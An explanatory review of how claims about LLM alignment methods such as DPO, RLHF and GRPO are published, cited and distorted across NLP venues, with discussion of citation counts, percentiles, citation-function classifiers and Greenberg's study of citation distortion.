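# How Claims About Alignment Techniques Spread Through NLP Venues: Evidence from Citation Analysis

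## Alignment techniques, their claims and where they are published

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. After this stage, the model writes fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Post-training then changes how it behaves. An alignment technique is a post-training method meant to make a model follow instructions or human preferences. Many of the people who develop these techniques work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. They publish new techniques in conference papers, preprints and company reports.

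A paper that introduces a technique usually claims that it works better than an earlier one. Other researchers then cite the claim, sometimes build on it and occasionally retest it. Whether the field can tell good claims from bad ones depends on how researchers do this, and citations are the most accessible record of it.

### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest technique. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers until it tends to imitate them. Most other methods start from a model already trained this way. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the model learns nothing from incorrect answers because it sees only correct ones.

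In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes pairs of answers and people mark which answer in each pair they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The usual algorithm for this step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is sensitive to its settings and needs four models loaded at once.

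Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but no separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, so DPO needs less compute. Researchers have since proposed many variants.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours the ones that score better than the rest of the group. The scores can come from a reward model or from a rule, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. *ReviewGuard* (2026), for example, used GRPO to train a model that writes peer reviews, sampling four candidate reviews for every paper.

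Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them, which saves a great deal of memory. Developers combine it with the other methods because it does not align a model by itself. *ReviewGuard* used LoRA to run GRPO and found that smaller matrices gave ratings that tracked papers' later citation counts noticeably less well. A result credited to GRPO can therefore depend on a LoRA setting.

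### What a technique claim contains

A technique claim is a checkable statement about a method, usually that it beats a named baseline on named tests. For example, *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) applies DPO to five models to make them handle citations the way users prefer. One result is that Llama 1B, after DPO on 1,206 preference pairs, agreed with human choices on 1,288 other pairs 11.8% more than the same model without DPO. This claim is limited to that model, method, training data, test set and baseline.

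| Part | In this claim | What the claim becomes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | DPO | Some sort of extra training helps |
| Baseline | The same model without DPO | DPO beats its rivals, RLHF included |
| Model size | Llama 1B, the smallest of the five | Models of any size gain this much |
| Data | 1,206 pairs from a dataset built for the study | Any preference data would do |
| Test | 1,288 pairs from the same dataset | DPO improves citing in general |
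| Size of gain | 11.8% | DPO helps, by an amount nobody can judge |

Model size affects the gains most. Llama 3B and Mistral Large gained roughly 9% each, and the average improvement was 5.76%. If this is a plain average over the five models, the remaining two, Llama 70B and Mistral Small, gained almost nothing combined. The claim that DPO improves agreement with users is a fair summary of the average, but it poorly predicts the result for Llama 70B.

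An improvement of 11.8% is also ambiguous, since it could mean 11.8 percentage points or 11.8% of the starting figure. A model that began at 60% agreement would reach about 72% under the first reading and about 67% under the second.

Claims about alignment techniques easily lose detail when surveys summarize them. Xiao and colleagues write that, compared with RLHF, DPO has proved "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" in various applications. The sentence names the method and the baseline but leaves out the models, data, tests and size of the differences, which readers have to look up in the three papers it cites. Surveys have to compress, and Xiao and colleagues do go on to list DPO's weaknesses, but a later author who copies only that sentence passes on a claim that nobody can check.

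Leaving out the models and tests behind a claim matters most when results conflict. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) notes that the papers introducing DPO and ORPO, one of its variants, both presented their method as superior to earlier ones, while later studies often found PPO better. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the later studies contradict the original claims or describe different situations.

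### Routes to publication

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main NLP conferences, including ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which researchers collectively call \*ACL. Most papers for these conferences now go through a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors first submit to a common pool, where at least three reviewers read each paper and an area chair summarizes their views in a meta-review. Authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and ARR does not make the reviews public. The authors can then commit the reviewed paper to a particular conference, whose own committee accepts or rejects it.

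ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) reports that ACL 2026 received 12,148 submissions and that authors later committed 6,564 papers. After senior area chairs made recommendations, the program chairs accepted 2,296 papers for the main track and 2,163 for Findings, together about two thirds of those committed. Findings began in 2020 for papers sound enough to publish but not selected for the main track. Papers in both tiers go through the same reviewing, and the chairs choose between the tiers partly to balance the programme, so a Findings label is weak evidence that reviewers found a fault.

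Reviewers are short of time. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) received 17,087 submissions in May 2026 and had 10,636 reviewers. At three reviews per paper, that is nearly five reviews each, up from under four in January. The *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026), in force since October, limits the number of papers ARR reviews to what its reviewers can handle. It guarantees review only to papers submitted with a qualified reviewer or chair.

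ACL Rolling Review (ARR) lists reviewers' duties in *Peer review process participants* as reading the paper, weighing its strengths and weaknesses, and judging whether it merits acceptance. It does not list running the code. Authors must include a limitations section and a checklist about their research practice, and ARR can reject a paper without review if either is deficient. ARR also welcomes reproduction studies and negative results, so researchers can submit failed re-tests.

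ACL Rolling Review treats papers that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline as contemporaneous, so authors need not compare their work with them in detail. The rule is reasonable, since researchers can't rerun every experiment each time a competing paper appears, but it also means that a new method can pass review without being tested against its most recent competitors.

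Reviewers for ACL 2026 caught many submissions that cited nonexistent literature. The organisers then checked the final versions of accepted papers, using software to flag suspect references and people to confirm them, and found more than 100 further papers with the same fault. They rejected those papers, which had already passed both steps of review. Reviewers had evidently paid less attention to reference lists than to the rest of the papers.

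Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference, that choose their own committees. Under the 2026 call for ACL's *Student Research Workshop*, authors could submit a new paper, which would receive at least three reviews, or a paper that already had ARR reviews, which the workshop's chairs would accept or reject without further review.

Much of the alignment literature goes to general machine learning (ML) conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, which run their own peer review. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, notes that InstructGPT, the best-known early application of RLHF to a general-purpose language model, appeared at NeurIPS and LoRA at ICLR. ARR forbids authors to have a paper under review at ARR and one of these conferences at the same time. After the meta-review, however, they can submit the paper anywhere, so a paper whose claims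 about a technique fared badly with one set of reviewers can go to another.

Authors can post a preprint on arXiv, a public server whose moderators screen for topic and form but do not referee the results. Since February 2024, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has let authors post and discuss a preprint under their own names at any point during review. Other researchers can therefore cite a claim before any reviewer has read it.

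Company technical reports and blog posts also need no outside review before publication. The company decides what to test, what to disclose and when to publish. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) includes such material in its survey because new techniques often appear there months or years before formal publication. Such a technique may be peer reviewed only after many people have started using it, or not at all.

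### The scale of the literature and the databases that cover it

\*ACL output grew from about 975 papers in 2015 to over 8,700 in 2025, by Jurgens's count. NLP papers at general ML conferences grew faster from a much smaller base, increasing roughly twentyfold over the same decade, as some authors moved between the two. Nobody can read a literature of this size, so tracing a claim through it requires databases, which differ in what they hold.

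The ACL Anthology is the association's free archive of full-text papers from the \*ACL conferences and journals and from some other NLP meetings, such as the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC). In June 2019 it held 44,894 research papers going back to 1965, according to *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (Mohammad, 2020). It does not include alignment papers published only at NeurIPS or ICLR.

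Google Scholar covers far more, an estimated 389 million documents across all fields in early 2018, including preprints. Because it has no interface for bulk data, Mohammad collected citation counts from the profile pages of authors with at least three Anthology papers. This yielded counts for about 74% of the Anthology and missed papers whose authors had no profile.

Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are the practical choices for large studies because both are open, cover many fields, and let researchers download records and citations in bulk. Semantic Scholar over-represents open-access work in English, according to *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026). It also returns far fewer results than Google Scholar. One query recorded in *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) returned 4,312 results on Semantic Scholar and 495,000 on Google Scholar, though the gap may be due as much to how each service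 matches words as to what it holds. OpenAlex sorts papers into broad subjects. Jurgens found that about 74% of the papers in his sample fell under the single label "Artificial Intelligence", which is too broad to help researchers find papers on DPO.

Jurgens merged six sources and removed duplicates by matching titles within each venue and year. A method's citations can still be split between a preprint and its refereed version, because ACL Rolling Review (ARR) asks authors to cite the refereed version in addition to the preprint or instead of it. A study that misses either record will undercount.

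### What nobody has yet measured

No published study appears to follow the claims made for an alignment technique through the papers that cite it. The closest is a citation analysis of reward models, the scoring component of RLHF. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) examined up to 300 papers a year from 2021 to 2025 on reward models, and as many on metrics for evaluating generated text. Reward models and these metrics do much the same job, yet fewer than 10% of all citations were between the two fields. Reward-model papers cited mostly work from ML venues, and almost 40% of their citations were to other work on reward models. Gehrmann classified citations by searching the cited paper's title or abstract for words such as "reward" and "policy". This shows which literature researchers draw on, but not whether they repeated a claim, used the method or disputed it.

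The SciTraj dataset is more directly about claims but less about alignment. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) links 32,559 NLP, ML and computer vision papers by type of relation, such as addressing a limitation or disputing a result. Disputes account for only 1.5% of the links. The software also links pairs of papers with similar content, so a link is not always a citation. The original LoRA paper is missing because NeurIPS is the only general ML conference included.

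Other studies measure related topics. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* separates citations that mention a model from those that show its use. That distinction is needed here, but the paper applies it to 62 language models rather than to training methods. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) also studies models, covering which ones NLP papers rely on over nine years of the ACL Anthology. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks RLHF, DPO and GRPO by name, but it counts keywords, and only in the 2–3% of arXiv papers that users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face pick out as notable. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) maps the divide between AI safety and AI ethics across 6,442 conference papers but does not follow individual methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines how alignment papers report their evidence,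 but its pilot covered only ten papers.

The available substitutes are citation studies of NLP as a whole, controlled re-tests of fine-tuning methods, and records of which methods people's software runs. Their results are hard to combine. The citation studies have by far the largest samples, but a pattern across tens of thousands of NLP papers may not hold for the papers about DPO. Re-tests evaluate the methods but don't show who read the results. Software records can show that people ran a method, but rarely which paper, if any, persuaded them to try it.

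## What a citation can and cannot measure

When one paper mentions another and lists it among its references, it cites it. Researchers who study citations mostly work with three measures.

A paper's citation count is the number of other papers that cite it. For the paper that introduced DPO, it shows roughly how many authors knew of the method and thought it worth mentioning. The citation percentile within topic and year ranks a paper from 0 to 100 among papers on the same topic from the same year. It shows whether DPO drew more attention than comparable work. Citation function is the role a citation plays in the citing paper, such as giving background or naming a method the authors used. It shows what people did with DPO, but somebody has to examine the text around every citation to determine it.

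These measures can't show whether DPO beats PPO, because authors can cite a claim without testing it. Classifying citations by function comes closest, since it can identify the papers that used the method or compared it with others, and those are the papers whose results are worth reading.

### Why raw counts mislead

A few papers receive most of the citations. Mohammad looked at 26,949 papers in the ACL Anthology published up to 2016 and found a mean of 45 citations per paper and a median of 12. Three quarters of the papers had 34 or fewer, and 6.4% had none.

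Citation counts are so skewed that averages and medians can rank venues differently. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 long papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. NAACL papers averaged 163 citations and ACL papers 98, but the median NAACL paper had 26 and the median ACL paper 32. NAACL contributed only 2,540 papers to the sample, and in 2019 it published BERT, one of the most cited papers in NLP. A single paper with 100,000 citations would raise the average of a group that size by about 39. An average over alignment papers probably also reflects a few famous ones.

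Age matters too, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Mohammad left out papers less than about two and a half years old for this reason. In Jurgens's comparison of venues, after allowing for the type of venue, papers from 2022 had about 42% fewer citations than papers from 2015, and papers from 2024 had about 69% fewer. Some of that gap may come from other changes over the decade, such as in the number of papers published. Still, raw counts don't adjust for the fact that PPO, from 2017, has had about six more years to collect citations than DPO, from 2023, and seven more than GRPO, from 2024.

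One remedy is to count only the citations each paper receives in a fixed period after publication. Ma and colleagues used one year for their trends over time. This adjusts for a paper's age but not for the growth of the field, which had many more authors who might cite a new paper in 2024 than in 2015.

Preprints cause a different problem, because a database may hold a preprint and its conference version as one record or two. *EchoReview* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites LoRA as a 2021 paper, and Jurgens cites it as a 2022 paper. Both are right, because the preprint came out in 2021 and the conference version in 2022.

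In a hypothetical case, a method's preprint has 300 citing papers and its conference version has 100, with 40 papers citing both. A researcher who looks up only the conference version finds 100 citations. Adding the two records gives 400, but this counts 40 papers twice, so the correct figure is 360.

Getting to 360 requires recognising that the two records are the same work, which is harder when authors change the title between versions. Zhang and colleagues kept only exact title matches when they looked papers up in Semantic Scholar, which avoids confusing one paper with another but loses papers whose titles changed. Merging the records also requires choosing a year. If LoRA counts as a 2022 paper, it is compared with other 2022 papers even though it had already been collecting citations for a year.

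### Ranking papers within a topic and year

An older way to make papers comparable is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact* (2020) reports that this method is often criticized because an average is a poor guide to the middle of a skewed distribution. In Mohammad's figures, a paper with 34 citations would score 34/45, or 0.76, and look below average, although it had at least as many citations as three quarters of the papers.

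Percentiles avoid this. *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) defines them so that a value of 90 means a paper is among the 10% most cited in its field and year, and 50 is the median. The paper with 34 citations would get about 75. Extreme counts also matter less, because no paper can score above 100.

Researchers still have choices to make when they calculate a percentile:

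- **Ties.** Many papers in a field have the same number of citations, so it is often impossible to draw an exact line around the top 10%, as *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach* (2024) points out. Suppose a group has 200 papers, of which 150 have fewer than eight citations and ten have exactly eight. A paper with eight could get anything from 75 to 80, depending on the rule for ties.
- **The comparison group.** Adding rarely cited papers to the group raises everyone else. An ACL main-track paper will rank higher if the group includes workshop papers.
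- **The topic.** A paper that applies DPO to machine translation could count as a translation paper or a language modelling paper, and its rank may differ between the two.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used such percentiles, among other citation measures, to test whether main-conference papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL drew more citations when they reported more powerful hardware. They measured hardware as the number of graphics processors (GPUs) times the peak speed of each. A language model assigned each paper to one of 29 NLP topics from its title and abstract. The analysis covered 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 and controlled for venue, year, topic, team size and number of organisations. The results differed greatly between citation measures.

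| Measure of citation | Difference with ten times the GPU capability |
|---|---|
| Percentile within NLP topic and year | 3.52 points higher |
| Percentile supplied by OpenAlex | 1.26 points higher, and possibly no difference |
| Citations plus one, on a logarithmic scale | 18.8% higher |
| Expected number of citations | 61.2% higher |
| Chance of being in the top 10% | 3.84 points higher |

These figures all describe the same papers. The 61.2% figure comes from a model that uses raw citation counts, so heavily cited papers strongly influence it. A paper that goes from 500 to 5,000 citations changes that result a lot but may gain less than one percentile point. The OpenAlex figure differs because OpenAlex ranks the papers against a different comparison group.

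Saying that papers with more computing power get 61% more citations gives a very different impression from saying that they rank three or four points higher. The second description is closer to what happens to a typical paper. Hardware also explained very little about which papers did well, since adding it to the model accounted for less than half a percentage point more of the variation in percentile.

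Like a raw count, a percentile doesn't show why a paper was cited. Two alignment papers can reach the 95th percentile, one because hundreds of teams trained models with its method and the other because hundreds of papers mention it in passing in their introductions.

### Sorting citations by function

*Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of citation function in NLP, classified 134,127 citations in over 20,000 papers. Two trained annotators first labelled every citation in 52 papers. Some functions were rare, so the team searched other papers for sentences likely to contain them, such as those with the word "future", and labelled those as well. This gave 1,969 labelled citations in six categories. The examples below are invented.

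| Function | Example | Labelled citations |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "DPO trains on preference pairs." | 1,021 |
| Use | "We trained our model with DPO." | 365 |
| Comparison or contrast | "Unlike DPO, our method needs no reference model." | 344 |
| Motivation | "DPO often produces overlong answers, so we studied length." | 98 |
| Extension | "We add a length penalty to DPO." | 73 |
| Future | "We plan to try DPO next." | 68 |

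Because the team went looking for rare functions, these counts overstate how common they are. Even so, more than half the citations were background.

The team then trained a classifier to label each citation. It used the wording of the sentence and its neighbours, the section of the paper, how often the paper cited the same work, and facts such as the age of the cited paper. The team added training examples from an earlier dataset, for a total of 3,083.

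Jurgens and colleagues measured its accuracy with macro F1. For each category, F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the program finds). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect classifier scores 1. Theirs scored 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the best earlier system and 0.14 for random guessing. Despite the improvement, this leaves many wrong labels among the 134,127.

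An example from the study's preprint, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), shows why citations are hard to classify. One sentence describes the image database ImageNet and cites it, which looks like background. But the sentence before it explains that the citing paper's own dataset was built from ImageNet, so the citation is a use.

Classifiers have improved since. Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested newer methods on the same six categories in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*. The best model trained for the task scored 0.70, and the best general-purpose language model prompted with instructions scored 0.62. The test had only 92 citations, and the general-purpose models were small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. All eight models did worse without the citation sentence, even when they could read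 the abstracts of both papers. Classifying citations therefore requires the full text of the citing papers, not just a list of references.

### What framing predicts about later citations

Jurgens and colleagues also asked whether the way a paper cites others predicts how often it will be cited. Their starting model predicted a paper's citation count after five years from its venue, year, topics, number of authors and number of references. Adding the functions of the paper's references improved the prediction by a small but statistically significant amount.

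Each additional citation to work that a paper used was associated with about 6% more later citations of that paper, compared with about 2.5% for each comparison and about 1% for each background citation. Jurgens and colleagues suggest that framing influences how other researchers receive a paper. Another possible explanation is that papers that use many existing tools and datasets come from larger projects, which would attract citations regardless of framing.

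The results for individual functions also seem fragile. Extension citations had no significant effect in the 2016 preprint, which used seven categories, but had a positive one in the 2018 version, which used six.

Two other findings in the preprint are more relevant to claims that a method beats its rivals. The share of citations that made comparisons fell steeply over the decades, and the remaining comparisons became concentrated on fewer papers. Jurgens and colleagues interpret this as growing agreement about which methods and problems are sound. But the same pattern would appear if researchers had become lazy about testing against rivals.

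The team also examined about 3.6 million requests to the ACL Anthology website from 2014 and 2015 to see which of a paper's references readers opened next. Compared with what chance would predict, readers more often opened papers that the first paper extended and less often opened papers it compared itself with. Many people who read that a method beats an earlier one may therefore never look at the earlier method's paper.

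It's unclear how much of this carries over to alignment. The data end in 2016, before DPO, GRPO or LoRA existed. They also include only citations from one Anthology paper to another, so the same study run today would miss every citation to LoRA's ICLR paper.

### Linking papers by claim

SciTraj, the dataset by Muntakim and colleagues, starts from sentences that make claims. Its 573,126 links came about as follows:

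1. The team took papers from 2015 to 2024 in three fields: 13,461 in NLP, 9,344 in machine learning and 9,754 in computer vision.
2. Software searched the papers for phrases that typically signal a contribution, a limitation, a future direction, a dispute or a cause. An example of a dispute is "We challenge many of the assumptions underlying this work".
3. A language model checked whether each sentence followed from the text around it, to weed out negated or hedged statements. This left 90,020 sentences, of which 3,360 expressed disputes.
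4. Starting from these sentences, the software linked pairs of papers with related content and labelled each link by the type of claim.
5. It added two further types of link from the similarity of abstracts alone. Very similar papers up to two years apart got the label "direct extension", and those at least five years apart got a label for updating older work.

The check in step 3 establishes only that a paper makes the statement, not that the statement is true or that it refers to the linked paper.

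Many of the 573,126 links aren't citations, so the 1.5% that are dispute links (8,331) don't give the share of citations that dispute the work they cite. Semantic Scholar had reference lists for 21,633 of the 32,559 papers, and these lists contained 138,049 citations to other papers in the dataset. At that rate, the full set of papers would contain about 208,000 such citations. More than half of the links must therefore join papers that don't cite each other, unless many pairs of papers have several links each. The number of dispute links isn't a count of disputes either, since there are about two and a half links for every dispute sentence.

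The similarity links also understate how often papers in one field cite papers in another. Machine learning papers had 0.19 times as many similarity links to NLP papers as random linking would produce, compared with 0.38 times for real citations. This is a serious weakness for studying alignment, where many methods move between the two fields.

Three graduate students checked the labels on a sample of 300 links. For each link, they saw the titles and years of both papers, the sentence and the label. A majority judged the label right for 79.9% of the links. The three agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Seeing the label first may have made them more inclined to accept it.

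Accuracy was highest for direct extensions, at 87%, and lowest for disputes, at 63%. The sample contained only 15 dispute links, so the true accuracy for disputes could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. The students also checked only links that the software had made, so they could not estimate how many disputes it missed.

The students also judged 70 chains of three or four linked papers and found 70% of them coherent. In a typical coherent chain, one paper suggested future work, another carried it out, and a third fixed a remaining limitation. SciTraj seems reasonably good for tracing how a line of research developed, which is its main purpose, but it is much less suitable for estimating how often researchers dispute each other's results.

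### Disputes and beaten baselines

Most of the false disputes in SciTraj arose because authors had written "unlike prior work" or "in contrast to" only to describe how their method differed. The six-category scheme has a related problem, because it puts all comparisons and contrasts in one category. Jurgens and colleagues combined them deliberately, because they found that many passages both compare and contrast, and they cared more about whether authors related their work to another paper than about which way the comparison went.

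For technique claims, the difference matters a great deal. Here are two invented sentences, both of which a classifier could reasonably label "contrasting":

- "Our method scores three points higher than DPO."
- "With equal tuning, we found no advantage of DPO over PPO."

The first sentence lists DPO as a baseline that the new method beats. This doesn't contradict the DPO paper, which never claimed DPO would beat every later method. If anything, it suggests people regard DPO as the method to beat. The second sentence contradicts a claim the DPO paper made. Papers that propose a new method nearly always include sentences like the first, so a popular and sound technique will collect hundreds of contrasting citations.

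Sorting citations by sentiment only partly helps. In *EchoReview*, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each citation as pointing to a strength, a weakness or neither, based on three sentences around it. These labels make sense for training an automated reviewer, which was their purpose, but a citation can mention a weakness without disputing the cited paper's claims, as in "DPO needs a second copy of the model in memory." They also counted adopting a method as indirect praise, although a team may adopt one because its software is convenient. Schemes that divide citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning have a similar problem when a paper reports beating a baseline, because that result doesn't necessarily contradict the claims made for the baseline.

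To count disputes properly, a researcher would have to record at least three things about each citation: which claim in the earlier paper it concerns, whether the later paper tested that same claim, and whether the result contradicted it. A new comparison of DPO with PPO could count as a dispute, but a comparison of DPO with a newer method would not. Recording this information requires careful reading, often of the results table as well as the citing sentence.

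### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Large studies have to use classifiers and accept their errors. A researcher who knows how often the classifier errs in each direction can at least correct the totals.

Suppose, in an invented case, that a classifier labels 24% of a technique's citations as use. Its sensitivity is 0.8, meaning that it catches 80% of the real uses. Its specificity is 0.9, meaning that it correctly rejects 90% of the other citations and wrongly labels the remaining 10% as use. Call the true share of uses *p*. The classifier's "use" labels then come from two places:

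0.24 = 0.8 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.10 + 0.70 × *p*

Solving for *p* gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.20, so the true share is 20%. With 1,000 citations, the numbers look like this:

| | Labelled as use | Labelled as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a use | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Really something else | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The total is only four points off because the 80 false labels and the 40 missed uses partly cancel out. A third of the individual "use" labels are wrong, and the correction doesn't identify which ones, so it can estimate the share of DPO's citations that are uses but can't produce a list of the papers that used DPO.

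The correction also requires fairly accurate error rates. The corrected share would be about 14% if the specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.9, and about 25% if it were 0.95.

Rare categories are much harder to measure. If 1% of citations are disputes, a very good classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, would label 2.8% of citations as disputes, and more than two thirds of those labels would be false. If a researcher mistakenly believed the specificity was 0.97, the corrected share would be negative.

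This calculation needs sensitivity and specificity for a single category, which macro F1 scores don't provide. Error rates measured on older NLP papers may not apply to recent alignment papers, where citation practices differ. The safest approach is to label a random sample of the citations in question by hand. With 500 citations, of which 20% are uses, a researcher could estimate specificity to within about three percentage points and sensitivity to within about eight. If disputes make up 1% of citations, the same sample would contain only about five, far too few to estimate sensitivity. For disputes, it makes more sense to read every citation the classifier flags and a large sample of the rest.

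## How claims change as they are cited

Sorting citations by function shows whether later authors used a method or only mentioned it, but not whether they described the evidence correctly. Checking this requires comparing what the citing authors wrote with what the cited paper reports. The best-known study to make this comparison is about a muscle disease.

### A medical claim that gained authority through citation

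Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied how medical papers cited the claim that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement about this in English-language papers listed in PubMed, a database of medical research, up to October 2007. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations between them on the subject.

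Only ten of the papers had experimental data on whether the protein was abnormally present in patients' muscles. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so citing authors weren't simply ignoring a group they distrusted.

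Reviews with no data of their own did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another, and found that 63% of them ran through a single review. Paths can grow much faster than citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 54 paths, because each of the ten papers also has an indirect path to each experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. The growth in paths exaggerates how much people wrote about the claim, but the paths show how heavily the literature relied on a few reviews.

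Greenberg also named several ways in which citations misrepresent evidence. The DPO examples below are invented.

| Distortion | In Greenberg's study | What it could look like for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors rarely cited the six papers with contrary data | Authors cite tests that DPO won and skip those it lost |
| Amplification | Authors cited reviews that had no data of their own | Authors cite a survey as proof that DPO works |
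| Diversion | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it found no protein in three of its five patients | Authors cite a mixed result as a success |
| Transmutation | A suggestion that the protein "may represent early changes" became a fact | A hope that DPO will suit larger models becomes a finding that it does |
| Dead-end citation | Nine of 37 citations about the timing of the changes led to papers that didn't discuss timing | A citation about safety leads to a paper that never measured it |

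Greenberg studied only the claim about β amyloid and did not test whether it was true. He classified the text himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. According to *Selective citation in scientific literature*, authors writing about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to cite a paper that found harm to health as one that did not. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies related to surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily but cited an article that questioned whether the operation works only twice.

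### Scoring how closely a citation matches its source

Reading every citation by hand limits how many claims researchers can follow. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) automated the comparison between citing sentences and the papers they cite. They started with about 42 million English-language papers from many fields and selected sentences that report something from a single source. They then used software to pick out the sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions.

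A model trained on human ratings compared the citing sentence with sentences from the cited paper and scored each pair from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (the same information). The highest score became the citation's fidelity score. This produced about 13 million sentence pairs, most with scores near 3.5.

Using the highest score gives citing authors the benefit of the doubt, because the best-matching sentence may not be the one they had in mind. The score also can't distinguish a mistake from a fair summary in broader terms. Chen and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly measure miscitation.

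They then looked at which features of a citation went with higher or lower scores, holding the others constant:

| Feature | Difference in fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Citing paper is in biology rather than physics | +0.245 |
| Citing paper is in computer science rather than physics | +0.039 |
| Citing paper is a review rather than a conference paper | +0.048 |
| Both papers are in the same field | +0.029 |
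| Cited paper is free to read | +0.024 |
| The papers share an author | +0.017 |
| Each additional year between the papers | −0.007 |
| Each additional 10,000 citations to the cited paper | −0.041 |

Most of these differences are tiny, and all the variables in the model together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. The largest relevant gap is between biology and computer science. Part of it may come from the software, which was trained to recognise results using the abstracts of medical papers and could be worse at finding them in a paper about DPO.

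Chen and colleagues also tested for a "telephone effect", in which researchers describe a result less accurately when they rely partly on a secondhand account. For example, two papers might cite the same result from the DPO paper, but only one also cites a survey that discusses DPO. The team found about 50,000 pairs like this across the sciences, matched by field and year. Papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on fidelity to the original. This is small on a five-point scale but about a quarter of the typical spread of scores in the main sample. Fidelity was also lower when the intermediary itself had matched the original poorly.

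This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the authors chose what to cite. Those who cite both an original and an intermediary may be covering more ground and summarising more loosely. Copying also might not explain the link between the intermediary's score and the later paper's score, since both papers could score poorly if the original states its result in an unusual way. However, some authors in the comparison group had probably read a survey without citing it, which would make the measured effect too small.

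### How later papers describe DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) claims that DPO learns from preferences at least as well as existing methods, including RLHF with PPO. The claim is about tasks such as controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue, and models with up to 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

The evidence in the DPO paper varies by task. For sentiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively and used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. DPO scored higher than PPO at every level of drift from the starting model. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared the results with human-written summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries won 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%, each at its best setting. When human raters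 compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

The comparison with PPO is weakest for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, but couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat even the base model, which had no preference training. As a rough substitute for PPO, they generated 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better. They leave for future work how DPO performs on much larger models and on unfamiliar kinds of input.

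The paper's abstract already omits some of this detail. It doesn't give the model sizes, and it calls DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". Xiao and colleagues repeat that phrase word for word in their survey, so their summary of the evidence repeats the inventors' own description of the method.

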